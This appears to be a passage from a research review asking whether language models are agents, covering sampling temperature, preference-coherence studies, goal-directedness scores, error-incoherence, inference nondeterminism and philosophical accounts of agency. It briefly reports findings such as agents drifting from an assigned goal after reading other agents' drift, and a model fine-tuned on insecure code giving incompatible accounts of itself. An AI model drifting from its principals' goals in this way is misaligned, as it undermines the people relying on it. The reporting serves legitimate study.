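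p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the next word after "The cat sat on the" is "mat" with probability 0.6, "sofa" with 0.3 and "roof" with 0.1. At T = 0.5 these probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the probability of "mat" approaches 1.

The weights and the text fix the probabilities, so nothing up to this point is random. A separate routine then picks a token, usually with a pseudo-random number. If "sofa" covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9 and the number is 0.72, the next word is "sofa". At temperature 0, the routine takes the most probable token. Hafez and colleagues credited language models with choice because the models sample their words. Under that condition, the same network would stop being an agent when its temperature was set to 0.

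A surrounding program adds the new token to the text and runs the network again. It can also give the network tools. If the network writes a command to search the web or run code, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. Some programs also save notes and include them in the text later. Most products sold as "AI agents" are networks in this kind of loop. Their weights, text, notes, pseudo-random generator and outside input determine what they do next. Adding parameters gives such a system more components, generating more tokens makes it run longer, and adding memory or tools changes its organisation.

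### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether the choices of more capable models fit together better. They tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

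P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the average for x is higher by 1 and the squared spreads add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If its actual choices closely match these predictions, one ranking, with some noise, accounts for them.

They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible results are cyclic. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1 per cent in the largest. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When they could answer freely, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

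Consistency alone doesn't make something an agent. A one-line program that always picks the alphabetically first option never produces a cycle, and a single ranking describes its choices perfectly. But that program would fail the test with gambles, so the results are stronger evidence together than separately. They are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because Mazeika and colleagues mostly plotted consistency against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a model can score higher because of either more parameters or better training.

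Forcing a model to choose may also create the preference that the experiment then measures. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reran comparisons between countries with a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose that option every time, according to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026).

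Another problem is that the remaining inconsistencies don't look like noise around one ranking. If they were, a model that preferred A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time would have to prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, by more than chance could explain. A model may be closer to a mixture of several rankings than to a single chooser that sometimes makes mistakes.

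Two later projects give qualified support to the original trend. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) scored how often models' choices avoided cycles. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.957 and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion scored 1.000, but these models come from different companies. No model did nearly as well at keeping its ranking of two options the same when a third was added.

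In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and start work on the ones they picked. More capable models had fewer circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) when choosing between questions to answer (r = −0.67). For professional tasks, the trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page (r = −0.25, p = 0.42). They consider the figures for all the models more representative, because choosing by position is also incoherent. That is reasonable, but learning to ignore the order of two options is a much smaller achievement than acquiring stable goals.

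### A stricter test of consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer an improved version at least as strongly. They compared 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome stayed the same or rose at every step up the ladder. "Reasoning" here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

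| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The middle model of the GPT-5.4 family beat the largest in both columns. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 60.0 per cent, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. This is true of the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score and hardly changed Opus's.

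The test would also give a perfect score to a model that ignored the improvements altogether, because a preference that stays the same on all seven rungs never falls. Opus had the highest score and notably flat curves, so its result may partly reflect how little the improvements affected its choices. It could still tell the rungs apart, since it picked the better one about 98 per cent of the time when the researchers showed it two from the same ladder side by side.

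### Preferences that don't affect the work

A preference that affects only the answers to a questionnaire is a weak goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences also affect the quality of a model's work. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the piece won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked near the top, and the other named one it had ranked near the bottom.

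Judges who didn't know which work was done for the favoured outcome preferred it 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work done after a direct appeal to try hard in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

One explanation is that the models treated the sponsor as fictional, as a person might. But when the promised outcome was generally harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done without a promised outcome. Promised outcomes can therefore affect quality, but the models' rankings didn't predict when they would. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation. This limits what *Utility Engineering* can show about agency, even if its trend is real.

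### Whether models use the abilities they have

If a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be applying it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one text-based task, a model measures wooden blocks with an inaccurate ruler and stacks two of them as high as possible. The researchers also tested measuring separately to find out how well each model could do it. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so with four of them a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. A model that measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages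 16.2 cm scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now outdated. None was fully goal-directed on every task. Each model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

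In an experiment by Everitt and colleagues, GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. A larger network may therefore be more capable without using more of its ability to pursue a goal. The experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the eight models also differed in design and training. It also measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and a model whose training rewarded short answers may have been pursuing brevity.

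*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks inside the network. The researchers altered an agent's environment and trained simple detectors, called probes, to look for information about the goal in its internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal also influenced it. Probes might eventually help to distinguish a system that plans from one that replays recorded actions without anyone moving the target, though a network can contain information that doesn't guide what it does.

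### Whether errors become more or less coherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures. A model can fail by doing the same wrong thing every time, as an agent with the wrong goal would, or by doing something different each time. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

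Suppose the correct answer is 0 and a small model answers 4, 2, 4, 2. Its average is 3, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is 1/10. If a larger model answers 1, −1, 1, −1, its bias is 0, its variance is still 1 and its error-incoherence is 1. The larger model gets the worst possible error-incoherence score even though it is far more accurate and its answers vary no more than the small model's.

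Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters and the same basic design. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger networks' remaining errors were more incoherent.

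Running time had a clearer effect than the number of parameters. In all the tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that these experiments don't establish that paper's conclusion. Harder questions take longer, for one thing, so difficulty could explain the pattern. But Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, and the longer ones were more incoherent but about as accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts.

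A blog post by RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In the discussion, the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed and said "coherence" had been a confusing name for the consistency of errors across samples. Their revised paper says the effect of model size depends on the experiment. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the same raw data and found that most of the usual measures of consistency improved with size.

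Error-incoherence also depends on the sampling routine. With a fixed prompt and no randomness, a model would always give the same answer, so its variance would be zero whatever its size or goals. The measure can help engineers know what kind of accident to expect, but it would be a poor threshold for agency.

### Separating size from training and tools

Graham and colleagues' main experiment changed a model's training but kept its size essentially the same. They wrote 175 questions that were clear and either important or easy to answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain contradictory replies. They asked a model each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question, or an average entropy of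 0.06 nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms).

They then tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on a narrow subject, which raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. One version, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when they asked it who it was. In some other versions, mixing ordinary material into the narrow training restored the original consistency. A network can therefore lose much of its consistency without losing any components.

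Training can also have the opposite effect. Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 after its first stage of training, when it had learned only to continue text. This early version passed their ladder test 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for the finished model with reasoning off. They had to score the early version by a different method, so the gap isn't exact, but it is larger than any gap between model sizes in their results.

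A model's behaviour also depends on what it has just read. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how models' answers to questionnaires shift with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models, when told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, usually kept to this goal under pressure. But when they first read a record of weaker agents drifting away from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. The weights were the same in both cases, so we may have to count the text as part of the agent if we want to say the agent has a goal.

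All these causes contribute to improvements in practical work. In October 2025, Mazeika and a different group of colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and later agents have scored higher. Completing such a project usually takes many steps towards one result, so this is evidence that AI systems have become better at pursuing goals that people give them. But the newer systems differed in training, tools and amount of reasoning as well as in their networks, and the index measures only finished work, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from size.

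### Rounding and open-endedness

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues trace this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips that do thousands of sums in parallel may not always combine them in the same order. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that token.

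Karelin and colleagues think this variation may matter for agency. They argue that meaning cannot make a difference if everything is predetermined. In their view, unrepeatable runs make a program more like a living thing and may help it to be open-ended, or able to produce new and useful behaviour without limit. They suggest that language models may owe some of their abilities to indeterminism. They add that the variation is especially noticeable in larger models, so on this account size could contribute to agency by making a system less repeatable.

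They also propose a test. If removing the randomness doesn't affect the system's behaviour, the randomness had no constructive role. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, comes close to carrying out this test. The researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

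He and colleagues found that the main cause was the number of requests the server was handling at once. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The variation therefore depends on what other users are doing, which makes it look random to any one user. After the researchers rewrote the main routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out the same.

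The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one comparison, but they do the same arithmetic in a fixed order, so there is no obvious reason for the model to become less able. Exact repeatability also helped with further training. In one experiment, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good answers, collapsed partway through when the program that generated answers and the program that learned from them rounded differently, but ran smoothly when the two matched exactly. This leaves Karelin and colleagues without evidence for their suggestion, though it doesn't prove that rounding noise never helps.

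Sampling at higher temperatures is more useful because it lets a model try several approaches to a problem. The draws are usually pseudo-random. As in the absent-minded driver problem, the benefit comes from variety, which does not require indeterminism.

### Whether language models are agents at all

Some philosophers think that none of these measurements could show that a language model is an agent. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran had proposed earlier with other colleagues. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and argue that a language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its own activity doesn't produce or maintain it. It also has no norms of its own, since its goals come from the people who train and use it. It meets the remaining condition only in part, because it isn't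 the lasting source of its interactions with the world.

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann reach a similar conclusion in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They belong to the enactive tradition, which holds that living things make sense of the world through what they do to stay alive. On their account, using language requires a body, participation with other people and something at stake, and a language model has none of these. Adding a trillion parameters wouldn't supply them, and neither would rounding noise, which can make a run unrepeatable but doesn't give the model a stake in anything.

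van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also want a threshold, but they deliberately don't require life or consciousness. For them, three things shape what an agent does and which goals it forms: its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual; its repertoire of possible actions; and its surroundings. Its actions and goals then change all three. A cat that has learned to enjoy pushing mugs off tables qualifies. A Mars rover doesn't, because people prescribe what it does.

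Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. As a way forward, they proposed combining a program that stores a model's experiences and reflections, like the one Joon Sung Park and colleagues built for characters in a simulated town, with tools like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Both are additions to the program around the network. They borrowed Steward's description of agents as "entities that things can be up to", but left aside how things come to be up to an agent, so their threshold doesn't depend on an open future.

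The two sides disagree about where an agent's goals must come from. Barandiaran and Almendros say they must come from the activity by which the system keeps itself going, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say they must come from the system's own history. Barandiaran and his earlier colleagues used *E. coli* as their main example of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that single-celled organisms qualify, because the reactions of these organisms seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have learned as individuals.

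Everitt and colleagues' score measures how fully a model pursues whatever goal the prompt contains, so the goal doesn't need to have either origin. Like the nurse who follows a doctor's instructions, a model may be acting toward a goal even if the goal's source makes it someone else's.

None of these accounts sets a minimum number of parameters. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same network with the same tools. One has a year of notes about its own successes and failures, which it consults and revises, and the other starts afresh every morning. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could count only the first as an agent, even though both have the same number of parameters, while Barandiaran and Almendros would reject both.
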